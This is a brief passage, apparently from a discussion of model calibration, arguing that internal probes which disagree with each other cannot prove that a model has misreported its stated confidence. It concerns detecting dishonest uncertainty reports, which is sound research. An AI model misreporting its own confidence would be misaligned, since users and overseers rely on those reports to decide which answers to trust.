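This reply works for someone who wants to know which answers to check, because they can use any signal that predicts errors among answers with the same stated confidence. It works less well for someone who wants to show that a model has misreported its uncertainty. If one well-tested probe gives an answer an 80% chance of being right, another gives it 50%, and the model states 65%, neither probe shows that the model's report is false.
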